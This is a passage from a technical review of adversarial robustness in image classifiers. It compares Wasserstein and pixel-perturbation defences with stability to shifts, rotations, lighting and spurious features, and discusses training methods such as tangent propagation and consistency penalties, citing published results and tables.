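Moving brightness between pixels also destroys less information than adding independent noise to each pixel. Independent pixel noise of variance *σ*² gives the total brightness of a *k*-by-*k* patch a variance of *k*²*σ*². The same noise on the flows gives a variance of 4*kσ*², because only flows across the patch's border change the total. For a 10-by-10 patch, the variance is 40*σ*² instead of 100*σ*². On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise.

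These radii are tiny compared with a translation. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is a distance of 1, about 76 times the median radius on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it is about 4,500 times the best median radius, which was 0.000223. The classifier with that radius labelled 77.57% of clean images correctly. Levine and Feizi found that the classifiers withstood attacks at radii about a hundred times larger than the certified radii, but they used the attack that Wu and colleagues later showed to be weak.

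*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) uses flows to check an existing network without random noise. Turning flows into an image involves only additions and subtractions, so the method merges this step into the network's first layer. The resulting network is equivalent to the original but takes flows as input, which for a 28-by-28-pixel digit means 1,512 numbers. Existing methods for certifying changes of bounded L1 norm then apply to it. Some flows would make a pixel's brightness negative, and excluding them gives a tighter guarantee but takes more computation.

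Smoothing over flows has also had mixed results outside images. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) found that it gave one-dimensional signals some protection against small perturbations, but was not a reasonable defence against larger ones. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) addresses a different problem, despite its similar name. Its ball surrounds the distribution of the whole dataset, and its distance measures how far images move within the space of all images, rather than how far brightness moves within one image.

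### Wasserstein training tested on shifts, turns and blur

Hu and colleagues ran the closest independent test of Lin and colleagues' idea. They trained networks on Wasserstein perturbations found with a stronger version of Wong and colleagues' attack. At one radius on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues' defended network had 82% accuracy under the original attack and 20% under the stronger version. Hu and colleagues then measured their own networks' accuracy on images with fixed shifts, rotations and blur. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

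| Change to the image | MNIST, standard | MNIST, Wasserstein training | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift by 10% of the width | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift by 20% of the width | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation by 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, 3 pixels wide | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
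| Blur, 7 pixels wide | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that Wasserstein training rarely helps with such changes, and that blur on CIFAR-10 is the only effective case. Their figures also show a gain of 6.5 points for CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20 degrees. On shifted CIFAR-10 images, the standard network lost only 1.2 points of accuracy even at the largest shift, perhaps because its training included random crops, so the comparison is not very informative. On MNIST, the standard network lost 50.6 points at the largest shift and the Wasserstein-trained one lost 43.5. Most of that difference comes from the Wasserstein-trained network's lower starting accuracy, and the final accuracies are only a point apart.

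These results do not contradict Lin and colleagues' flip counts, because adversarial training in a Wasserstein ball is a different method from a gradient penalty, and the networks and datasets also differ. But the results show why accuracy on the shifted images matters, since a defence based on moving brightness can make a network lose less accuracy under translation and still leave it no more accurate on the translated images than an ordinary network.

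Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disappointing results. First, shifted images are too far from the originals. They measured a Wasserstein-1 distance of 2.0 to 2.2 for a shift of 10% of the image's width, and 3.7 to 4.2 for a shift of 20%. Their defence did not protect against perturbations that large. Second, the common shortcut of moving brightness only within 5-by-5 neighbourhoods cannot represent a shift of more than 2 pixels.

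The other reason is that a Wasserstein ball contains far more than natural movements. In a shift, all the brightness moves by the same distance in the same direction. The ball also includes images in which a few scattered pixels swap brightness with their neighbours, and an attack will use these if they raise the loss more. Training then makes the network resist scattered changes that no camera would produce.

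Hu and colleagues propose restricting the ball to smoother movements, for example by limiting the variance of the displacement, which is the average squared distance that brightness moves minus the square of its average displacement. The variance is zero for a pure shift of any size and positive for any movement that sends brightness in different directions. But the limit is not convex, so existing methods for returning an attack to the ball cannot easily include it, and Hu and colleagues did not test it. Lin and colleagues' penalty might benefit from a similar restriction, because it also acts on every local movement of brightness and gives no special weight to movements of the picture as a whole.

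## Why a gain on one kind of stability may not carry over to the other

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the Euclidean penalty made a network far more robust to small perturbations but only slightly more stable to vertical shifts, so the gain largely failed to transfer. Engstrom and colleagues found a trade-off on MNIST, where adversarial training reduced accuracy on shifted digits.

A trade-off is necessary only if no classifier could have both kinds of stability, and people come close to having both on small photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would correctly label about 90% of CIFAR-10 images after an attack bounded at 8/255, and people also recognise objects that have moved or turned. (The attack targeted a network, so one aimed at people might do more damage.) A trade-off at this bound therefore probably comes from the network, the training method or the amount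 of data, not from the two goals. With the larger bounds common on MNIST, some balls contain digits of another class, so a network that is constant on such a ball is too invariant because it ignores changes that alter the class.

### Reach: a score that is flat only at the training image

Suppose a picture slides sideways by *t* pixels, and the right class leads the others by

*s*(*t*) = cos(2π*t*/16)

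The network is correct while its lead *s* is positive. At the training image, where *t* = 0, the lead is 1 and its slope is zero. The lead shrinks to zero at 4 pixels and stays negative until 12. This direction adds nothing to a gradient penalty at *t* = 0, so the penalty is the same for this network as for one whose lead stays at 1 however far the picture slides, and training with it does not favor the stable network.

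Adversarial training in a small ball barely helps, because the ball includes only very small slides. If bilinear interpolation moves a sharp black-and-white edge by a fraction of a pixel, the values beside the edge change by the same fraction of the full black-to-white range. A bound of 8/255 therefore allows a slide of only 0.03 pixels, over which the lead falls from 1 to 0.9999. A penalty on curvature would do better here, since the cosine curves at *t* = 0, but it would not penalize a lead that stays constant for two pixels and then drops sharply.

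The cosine is an invented example, but real networks can behave similarly. Engstrom and colleagues saw many separate peaks when they plotted a network's loss against shift and angle. Robustness to pixel changes can also end abruptly just beyond the training bound, as it did for an MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

One objection is that a training set contains more than one image. If it held the same picture at random positions, the average squared slope would be (2π/16)²/2, or about 0.077, and a penalty could reduce it only by flattening the wave. Ordinary photographs show similar objects in different places, which may produce a weak version of this effect and could explain why the Euclidean penalty helped somewhat with horizontal shifts. Limited reach can explain why a gain fails to carry over, but not why the other kind of stability would get worse, because flattening the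 score at one position does not make it steeper at another.

### Direction: leaving the set of natural images

Researchers often picture natural images as lying on a thin curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel values. Moving or rotating a letter keeps the image on this surface, whereas adding faint noise takes it off. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) measured where adversarially perturbed images lie relative to the surface in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*.

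They made a dataset called FONTS by applying random shifts, turns, slants and changes of size to the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Since they had written the program that produced the images, they could search for the nearest image it could make from the same letter and typeface. They attacked a network with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3 and ran this search on the perturbed images. The nearest image was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation had left the surface nearly at right angles. They got the same result on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, with a cruder test that approximated the surface around each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

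Most random noise would pass this test too. The transformations in FONTS have six adjustable numbers and the images have 784 pixels, so on average only 6/784, or 0.8%, of a random perturbation's squared length lies along the surface. The result therefore reveals little about what is special in adversarial perturbations, but it helps explain the lack of transfer. Nearly all directions in a small ball are ones that no shift, turn, slant or resizing would produce, and adversarial training works mainly on those.

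Stutz and colleagues also looked for errors on the surface itself, by changing the numbers that generate an image instead of its pixels. On FONTS, this meant searching for the worst shift, turn, slant and size within a range. For handwriting and pictures of clothing, they trained an image generator for each class and changed its hidden values. One change removed the tail of an 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial perturbations.

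As the training set grew from 250 images to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of the search along the surface both fell, but the success rate of the ordinary pixel attack hardly changed unless the network had adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the surface are just ordinary generalisation errors. This is plausible for FONTS, but its training letters already had random shifts and turns, so a larger training set covered the tested transformations more densely. The experiment does not show that more data would help with a kind of variation missing from the training set.

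Their results also give some evidence that test accuracy and robustness to pixel perturbations need not trade off. On FONTS, adversarial training matched the test accuracy of ordinary training when it used roughly one and a half to two times as much training data. With a fixed amount of data, however, adding training on worst-case images from the surface to ordinary adversarial training improved test accuracy but reduced robustness to pixel perturbations.

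### Conflict: what a linear classifier loses by ignoring position

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, give a case where one kind of stability directly reduces the other. They consider wrap-around shifts, also called circular shifts. A linear classifier computes the score Σ *wᵢxᵢ* and compares it with a threshold. Averaged over all *d* circular shifts of an image, the score is

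(1/*d*) · (Σ *wᵢ*) · (Σ *xᵢ*)

If the scores for all shifts of an image fall on the same side of the threshold, their average does too. That average depends only on the image's total brightness, so the classifier can separate two classes, with all their shifts, only if every image in one class has a higher total brightness than every image in the other. The margin is widest when all the weights are equal, in which case the score depends only on total brightness.

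Take two images with a background of 0. One has a single pixel at +1 and the other has the same pixel at −1. A linear classifier that may use position puts its boundary halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. A classifier that has to ignore position puts its boundary where the pixels add up to zero. An attacker can reach it from the first image by subtracting 1/*d* from every pixel, a change with an L2 norm of 1/√*d*. For 1,024 pixels, the margin falls from 1 to 1/32, and the attack changes no pixel by more than 1/1024. (Singla and colleagues define the margin as the gap between the two classes, so their figures are twice as large.)

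Most of this loss occurs because the classifier is linear. A nonlinear classifier can also ignore position, for example by adding the brightest pixel value to the darkest one and checking the sign of the sum. The smallest attack on the first image then lowers the bright pixel to ½ and another pixel to −½, which has an L2 norm of √½, or about 0.71, however many pixels there are. No classifier that ignores position can have a larger margin on both images, because a bright dot in one place and a dark dot in another are only √2 apart. Ignoring position therefore forces the margin down from 1 to 0.71, and the restriction to linear functions reduces it further to 1/32.

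Training may still produce the fragile solution. Singla and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with average pooling learns the equal-weights boundary from these two images. The convolutional networks they trained also changed their predictions at an L2 distance of about 1/√*d*. Fully connected networks, where each first-layer unit has its own weight for every pixel, kept theirs up to a distance of nearly 1.

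The best-controlled test on real images used one network design for MNIST and varied only the width of the wrap-around border. Shift consistency rose from 18% with no border to 98% with the widest, and the more consistent networks were less robust to PGD. Singla and colleagues also compared different designs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AlexNet and vision transformers had lower shift consistency than the ResNets and higher accuracy under attack, but this is weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other ways.

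The effect can also reverse. Singla and colleagues made two datasets of artificial signals, each signal 2,000 values long. In the first, the training signals were random and at right angles to each other. In the second, they were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example when each class had 50 signals.

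| Signals | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so its shifts stay within the space that the training signals already span. But the shifts of one random signal spread over all 2,000 dimensions and bring the two classes closer together. Whether shift invariance reduces robustness therefore depends on the data.

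### Two theorems about small perturbations and movement

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves a trade-off for all classifiers, including nonlinear ones, but only in a simple statistical model. Every image has a class *y* of +1 or −1. One strong feature averages *y*, and each of *d* weak features averages only *yη* and has random noise of standard deviation 1.

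Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, *η* is 0.02, and the strong feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. The sign of the strong feature and the sign of the sum of the weak features each give the right class 97.7% of the time. An L-infinity perturbation of 2*η*, or 0.04, can reverse the sign of every weak feature's average. The sum is then right only 2.3% of the time, while the strong feature is still right 97.3% of the time. A shift or turn instead moves the strong feature to another position, so a classifier that reads the old position finds a weak feature there and is right about 51% of the time. A classifier that adds up weak features away from the affected positions loses almost no accuracy.

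If the strong feature can move to *N* positions, the theorem states that for every classifier

average of the two worst-case error rates ≥ ½ − O(1/√*N*)

The last term shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √*N*. When *N* is large, no classifier does much better than one that always answers +1, which averages ½. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give *N* = 49.

The theorem builds on an earlier model by Tsipras and colleagues. Stutz and colleagues object to that model because the attacker can change the true class, and the numbers above have the same problem. After the attack, the strong feature of a typical image favours the original class, but the 10,000 weak features together favour the other class just as strongly, so even someone who knew exactly how the images were generated could only guess the class. Tramèr and Boneh say that such models are much simpler than real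 data and need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

In 2021, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?*, proved a related result. In their model the strong feature sits at the centre of the image, where a turn does not move it, and it matches the class with probability *p*. The weak features follow a fixed pattern of positive and negative signs, which a turn rearranges. If *A* is the accuracy under small adversarial perturbations and *S* is the accuracy after a random turn, both of their bounds come down to one inequality:

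*A* + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) · *S* ≤ 1

If the two accuracies are equal, the inequality allows them to be as high as *p*. With *p* = 0.9, both can be 0.9, and a classifier that reads only the central feature achieves this. With *p* = 0.5, they can add up to at most 1, a severe trade-off. Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that the two cannot both be high therefore follows only when the central feature is unreliable.

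### Training one network for both

Tramèr and Boneh found a smaller conflict in trained networks than in their theorem. They trained networks on the worse of two changes to each image, an L-infinity perturbation or a shift of up to 3 pixels with a rotation of up to 30 degrees. They counted an image as correctly classified only if neither attack succeeded.

On MNIST, with a bound of 0.3, the jointly trained network scored 83.8%. Networks trained against only one attack scored 91.4% against pixel perturbations and 94.6% against shifts and turns, but each failed almost completely against the other attack. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 4/255, the jointly trained network scored 65.7%, compared with 71.0% for a network trained only against pixel perturbations. The jointly trained networks thus scored about 5 to 8 percentage points lower than those trained only against pixel perturbations.

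Some of this loss in accuracy is avoidable. Tramèr and Boneh point out that shifting or rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edge. A program could check for these pixels and send each image to a network trained against only the matching type of attack. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would be higher than that of the jointly trained networks. Those networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so they could meet both demands there but failed to generalise. More training data might narrow the gap.

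A classifier that resists each attack separately can still be vulnerable to an attacker who combines them. When Tramèr and Boneh split the attacker's allowance between a smaller movement and a smaller pixel perturbation, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10.

Kamath and colleagues studied random rotations and shifts rather than worst-case ones. Their networks became easier to fool with small perturbations as the range of rotations used in training widened, and raising the perturbation bound in adversarial training made the networks change their predictions more often when images were rotated or shifted. They found the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and with a second form of adversarial training.

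However, these experiments mainly measured how often the classifier's prediction stayed the same, and the effect is milder when measured by accuracy. The table gives some of the results for one network design on CIFAR-10, in percent. The attack is PGD at 8/255, and the rotations are random, up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | After a random turn |
|---|---|---|---|
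| Ordinary | 92.89 | 0.05 | 33.99 |
| Random turns | 85.00 | 0.00 | 83.78 |
| Adversarial | 80.08 | 44.88 | 33.07 |
| Adversarial, then random turns | 85.46 | 0.00 | 83.99 |
| Random turns, then adversarial | 81.03 | 45.80 | 33.19 |
| Adversarial on turned images | 54.60 | 32.79 | 53.69 |
| Curriculum | 64.96 | 36.01 | 61.41 |
| Random turns, then curriculum | 66.58 | 37.16 | 63.04 |

In this test of one network, the gain in adversarial robustness did not carry over to rotated images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on them by less than one point, although it lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points. When the network was trained for one goal and then the other, the second stage erased the gains from the first.

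The curriculum applies an adversarial perturbation to a randomly rotated image and gradually increases the rotation range from 120 to 150 to 180 degrees and the perturbation bound from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. This improved all three accuracies by 3 to 10 points compared with training at full difficulty from the start. The design and the attack were the same, so part of the apparent trade-off had come from the training schedule. Most of the improvement on clean and rotated images came from raising the perturbation bound gradually. When Kamath and colleagues kept the bound at 8/255 and widened only the rotation range, accuracy on rotated images was 55.54%.

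Even the best curriculum result is far below the best result for either goal alone. Clean accuracy falls especially far, to 26 points below ordinary training.

### Features: adversarial training changes the cues

Adversarial training may also change which features a network relies on to recognise a class. Core features, such as a seabird's shape, help define the class, while spurious features, such as the water behind the bird, only accompany it in the training data. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows how defending against small perturbations can make a network rely more on spurious features.

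Suppose a linear model predicts a number from a core feature *x*₁ and a spurious feature *x*₂ that equals *x*₁ throughout the training data. Weights of (1, 0) and (½, ½) give the same predictions on that data. An attacker with an L2 bound of *ε* can change the output by up to *ε* times the L2 norm of the weights, which is 1 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weights toward the second pair, which relies on both features. The resulting model makes errors when *x*₂ no longer equals *x*₁, as when the seabird stands on grass.

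With an L-infinity bound, the attacker's effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both pairs, so splitting the weight brings no benefit. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the attacker's effect falls to a third. Moayeri and colleagues derive the adversarial loss for linear regression with Gaussian data, and their simulations with five features show the same pattern. L1 and L2 training increased reliance on spurious features, while L-infinity training did so only when those features had a larger scale.

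They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained with the L2 norm and ten with L-infinity, on ImageNet and related datasets. ImageNet-9 places objects on new backgrounds, taken either from another image of the same class or from an image of any class. A larger drop in accuracy from the first version to the second means the network relies more on the background. The drop was larger than for an ordinary network in nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L-infinity networks. Waterbirds places land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and the accuracy gap between the two was larger in all ten L2 networks and six of the L-infinity ones. The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on the background is therefore strong for L2 training, but the results for L-infinity training, which is more common, could easily be chance.

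Adversarially trained networks also kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects. On ImageNet-C, a set of images with added noise, blur and other damage, the two kinds of network kept about the same share. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this difference between the datasets to spurious features, since the damage in ImageNet-C affects the object and its background alike. But ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and the object's rotation, so the networks may have had trouble recognising the objects themselves.

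Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions under which L-infinity perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. They fit a linear classifier to artificial data, perturb the data against it, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They test both on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the class. The second classifier did better in a wide range of settings when the spurious correlation was moderate, but when the correlation was strong, it did better only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one.

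An L-infinity perturbation subtracts the same amount from the average strength of each feature, so the weaker feature loses a larger share of its strength. For a rough calculation, suppose the core feature has a strength of 1 and the spurious feature has a strength of 1.5 but points to the right class only 75% of the time. The spurious feature's average strength is then 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 1.5, or 0.75. Subtracting 0.1 from each feature leaves 0.9 and 0.65, so the spurious feature falls from 75% of the core feature's strength to 72%. If the spurious feature instead points to the right class 95% of the time, its average strength is 1.35, and the same subtraction raises the ratio from 135% to 139%.

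Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they perturbed the data at every training step, as in normal adversarial training. All their experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data, because it is hard to measure how learnable a feature is in real photographs. Their result could explain why Moayeri and colleagues got such mixed results with L-infinity networks, but no experiment on images has tested this.

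### Features: fine detail and broad patterns

The cues also differ in spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying broad changes in brightness and high frequencies carrying fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same L2 norm. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training made the network much more robust to high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the lowest ones. Training on images with random noise had the same effect.

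This matches the results for larger changes to an image. Adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and many kinds of blur, which mostly affect fine detail, but reduced it under fog and low contrast, which change broad patterns. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was 85.66% accurate and the adversarially trained one 55.29%. This is direct evidence that a gain on small perturbations can come with a large loss on an in-class variation, here one that resembles a change in lighting.

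Frequency does not explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog but lacked its structure. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%.

The frequency account also makes the wrong prediction for shifted digits. Shifting an image by one pixel moves a wave 2 pixels long by half its length, but a wave 32 pixels long by only 1/32 of its length, so a network that relies on broad patterns should be more stable to small shifts. This fits the lower flip probability that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for one L-infinity defence, but not Engstrom and colleagues' results on MNIST. MNIST networks may resist perturbations in another way. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of their L-infinity network had learned to ignore pixel values below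 the bound. This works well on a black background but doesn't help with shifts.

Other training methods may not cause the same loss. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which applies a varied set of image transformations chosen to improve accuracy on clean images. It improved accuracy for nearly all the kinds of damage they tested, including high-frequency and low-frequency ones.

Adversarial training also changes which ordinary images a network gets right. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 of them, and the adversarially trained one alone on 2,140. Adversarial training therefore lowered overall accuracy by 5.7 points, despite a gain on about 4% of the images. This share ranged from about 3% to 5% with other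 network designs and perturbation bounds.

Zhang and colleagues argue that fine detail in these 2,140 images misleads the ordinary network. When they filtered out the high frequencies, the network classified 31.8% of the images correctly. When they transplanted the detail onto other images, the wrong class carried over in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail's misleading effect depended on its original setting.

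The filtering result is weaker evidence than it appears because the ordinary network misclassifies all 2,140 images by definition, so no alteration can lower its score. Two ordinary networks with different random starting values would also disagree on some images, and filtering might correct some of those errors too. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison. They did find that adversarially trained networks of different designs gained on largely different images, so the gain may come partly from borderline cases.

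Their cropping test supports this reading. Cropping 2% of the picture at the edges and enlarging the rest removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the group and added 873 others. For each of these images, a barely visible variation within the class switched at least one of the two networks from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

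## Training directly for large in-class variation

Training against small pixel perturbations gives little stability to shifts, rotations or new lighting, so to get that stability, training usually has to include those changes. The most direct methods require a formula for the change, such as the one for rotation. Without a formula, the trainer can use methods that need only several photographs of the same object, or two collections of photographs taken under different conditions. Another option is to redesign the network so that its output barely changes when the picture moves.

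### A known direction: tangent propagation

In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991) proposed training a network so that its output has a chosen slope along particular transformations of the input. They were interested in character recognition, where a small shift, rotation or change of size leaves the character the same, so the slope should be zero.

Let *x*ₛ be the image *x* after a transformation of size *s*, such as a shift of *s* pixels. The tangent vector *τ* lists how fast each pixel value changes as the transformation begins:

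*τ* = (*x*ₛ − *x*)/*s* for very small *s*

For an output *f*, tangent propagation adds this penalty to the loss:

*λ* · Σ (∇ₓ*f* · *τ*ₖ)²

The sum runs over the chosen transformations, and *λ* sets the strength. The product ∇ₓ*f* · *τ*ₖ is the rate at which the output changes as transformation *k* begins. It multiplies the output's slope with respect to each pixel by the rate at which that pixel changes, then adds the results.

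In a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, a small bilinear shift of *s* pixels to the right lowers the third pixel to 1 − *s* and leaves the others unchanged, so *τ* = (0, 0, −1, 0). If the output has slopes (1, −1, 0, 1) with respect to these pixels, the Euclidean penalty is 3, but the tangent penalty is zero because the shift changes only the third pixel, where the slope is zero.

Penalising a classifier's sensitivity to two shifts and a rotation constrains it in only three of the 3,072 directions in which a small colour image can change. This avoids the oversmoothing that Lin and colleagues attributed to the Euclidean penalty, but an attacker can still use almost any direction.

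Tangent propagation is also closely related to the Wasserstein penalty. For a sideways shift, tangent propagation penalises the square of the change in output per pixel of shift, whereas the Wasserstein gradient norm only gives an upper bound on the change in loss per pixel. In the earlier example, the loss rose by 1 per pixel of shift and the norm was √5, so a tangent penalty on the loss would be 1 and the Wasserstein penalty would be 5. Tangent propagation is therefore more precise for translation alone, but the trainer has to choose the transformations in advance.

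The amount of computation grows with the number of transformations rather than pixels, because each transformation requires only one directional slope. Simard and colleagues report that the method made learning faster. However, it measures the slope only at the training image. In the earlier example, where the lead follows a cosine as the picture slides, the penalty is zero even though the network fails after 4 pixels.

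### A known transformation: comparing two versions

A trainer who can compute the transformed image *x′* can compare the network's outputs directly. A consistency penalty has the form

*λ* · *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*))

where *D* measures the difference between two outputs, for example by their squared distance. In the cosine example, a shift of 6 pixels lowers the lead from 1 to −0.71. The squared difference is about 2.9, so the penalty is large even though the slope at the original image is zero. Drawing a new shift at each training step covers the whole range over time.

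Such a penalty helps with large changes only if *x′* contains them. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) made *x′* by adding Gaussian noise to the image, aiming for stability to compression, resizing and slight cropping. In one of their examples, a network gave the class "fox" a score of 27% in one video frame and 63% in the next, although the frames looked the same.

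They computed the ordinary loss only on the clean image. Training the network to do its main task on noisy copies as well had lowered its score on an image-ranking test from 7,312 to 6,300, or to 5,065 with stronger noise. The penalty requires processing two images instead of one, so to limit the extra computation, they first trained the network normally and then used the penalty to adjust only its final layers. The resulting network was better at detecting near-duplicate images under all three kinds of distortion.

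With small Gaussian noise, though, this penalty is similar to a Euclidean gradient penalty, as in Bishop's analysis, so it is not specific to shifts or rotations.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, used real transformations instead. They allowed shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees, and minimised the average of

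*L* + *λ* · max over *x′* of *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*))

They searched for a bad *x′* either by trying ten random versions, as in worst-of-10 training, or by taking five steps of a gradient search. One choice of *D* was the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. They tested on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with the same 775 combinations per image as Engstrom and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five training runs.

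| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN clean | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
| Random shifts and rotations | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| Random, with KL penalty | 89.47 | 73.22 | 96.23 | 90.92 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76 | 71.17 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| Worst-of-10, with KL penalty | 90.41 | 77.47 | 96.13 | 92.71 |
| Gradient search, with KL penalty | 89.98 | 78.93 | 96.14 | 92.42 |

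Adding the penalty to random training raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15 points. The resulting accuracy was slightly better than that of worst-of-10 training without the penalty, and training took much less computation because it needs only one random version of each image. Trying 20 versions instead of 10 added little accuracy but made training take about three times as long.

The gradient search did well here even though it is a weak attack on shifts and rotations. Training probably needs only a steady supply of fairly difficult versions, unlike a test, which has to find a version that causes an error if one exists.

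Yang and colleagues chose *λ* by grid accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalised networks. But the penalty improved grid accuracy over a wide range of *λ*, so this choice can't explain most of the gain.

### When stability costs no accuracy

Yang and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, stability to such transformations need not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. They divide all images into separate sets, each containing the versions of one picture. If the label does not depend on which version appears, the best possible prediction is the same for the whole set, so a classifier can give one answer per set without losing accuracy.

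The argument fails for pixel balls because the balls around similar images overlap. If a classifier had to give a constant output on every ball, overlapping balls would have the same output, so a chain of them could give images of different classes the same output.

Real training only approximates the theorem's conditions. The search uses the same range around every training image, so these ranges can overlap too. For example, an image already tilted by 20 degrees may end up tilted by 50. With limited data, every alternative to standard training in the table loses clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, by up to 2.6 points. On SVHN, where house numbers naturally appear at different angles, every alternative except plain random training gains accuracy.

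The theorem is about accuracy on clean images, not robustness to pixel perturbations. Yang and colleagues ran no pixel attacks in their main experiments, but Kamath and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations alone had 0% accuracy under a pixel attack. A consistency penalty on rotated images constrains the network along the same few directions, so there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

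### A known grouping: the conditional variance penalty

Sometimes nobody can write a formula for the change, but the dataset records which images show the same object. It might contain several photographs of one person in different light, for example. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, use such groups to identify what a classifier should ignore. Their training objective is

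average loss + *λ* · average of Var(*f*(*X*) | *Y*, ID)^*ν*

Var(*f*(*X*) | *Y*, ID) is the variance of the network's output among images with the same class *Y* and the same object identity ID. The exponent *ν* is 1 to penalize the variance and ½ to penalize the standard deviation. Another version uses the variance of the loss instead of the output.

Suppose a network estimates the probability that a person is wearing glasses. For two photographs of Anna with glasses, it gives 0.9 and 0.5, which have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04. For two photographs of Ben without glasses, it gives 0.2 both times, so the variance is zero. With *ν* = 1, the penalty is the average of the two variances, 0.02. Training with this penalty pushes Anna's two outputs together but does not discourage differences between her outputs and Ben's.

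An unconditional variance penalty would treat all four outputs as one group. Their variance is about 0.08, and much of it comes from the difference between the two people, which the classifier needs. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen explain that unconditional penalties can protect against a general set of changes in the data distribution, such as a ball of nearby distributions. The conditional penalty is meant for changes in "style", the features that can vary without changing the class. They prove robustness to style changes for classification in a partly linear model of how images arise.

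For a group of two images, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between the outputs. The penalty is then a consistency penalty in which the second version of the image is another photograph instead of a computed transformation. It can therefore cover changes in pose, lighting and background, provided that the photographs vary in these ways. If all the photographs of a mug show it on the same desk, the penalty does not stop the network from using the desk as evidence. An object with only one photograph contributes nothing to the penalty. The extra computation is small because the images are already in the training set, so most of the extra work is collecting and labelling the groups.

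### Learned variation: training with a generator

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a method for cases where the trainer has neither a formula nor groups. The trainer collects two sets of images, such as traffic signs by day and by night, which need not show the same signs. An image generator *G* learns to turn an image from the first set into one that could belong to the second. The experiments date from 2020.

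The generator, called MUNIT, separates what an image shows from its style. Two numbers, *δ*, set the style of the new image, such as how dark it is. The classifier then trains to minimise the average of

max over *δ* of *L*(*G*(*x*, *δ*), *y*)

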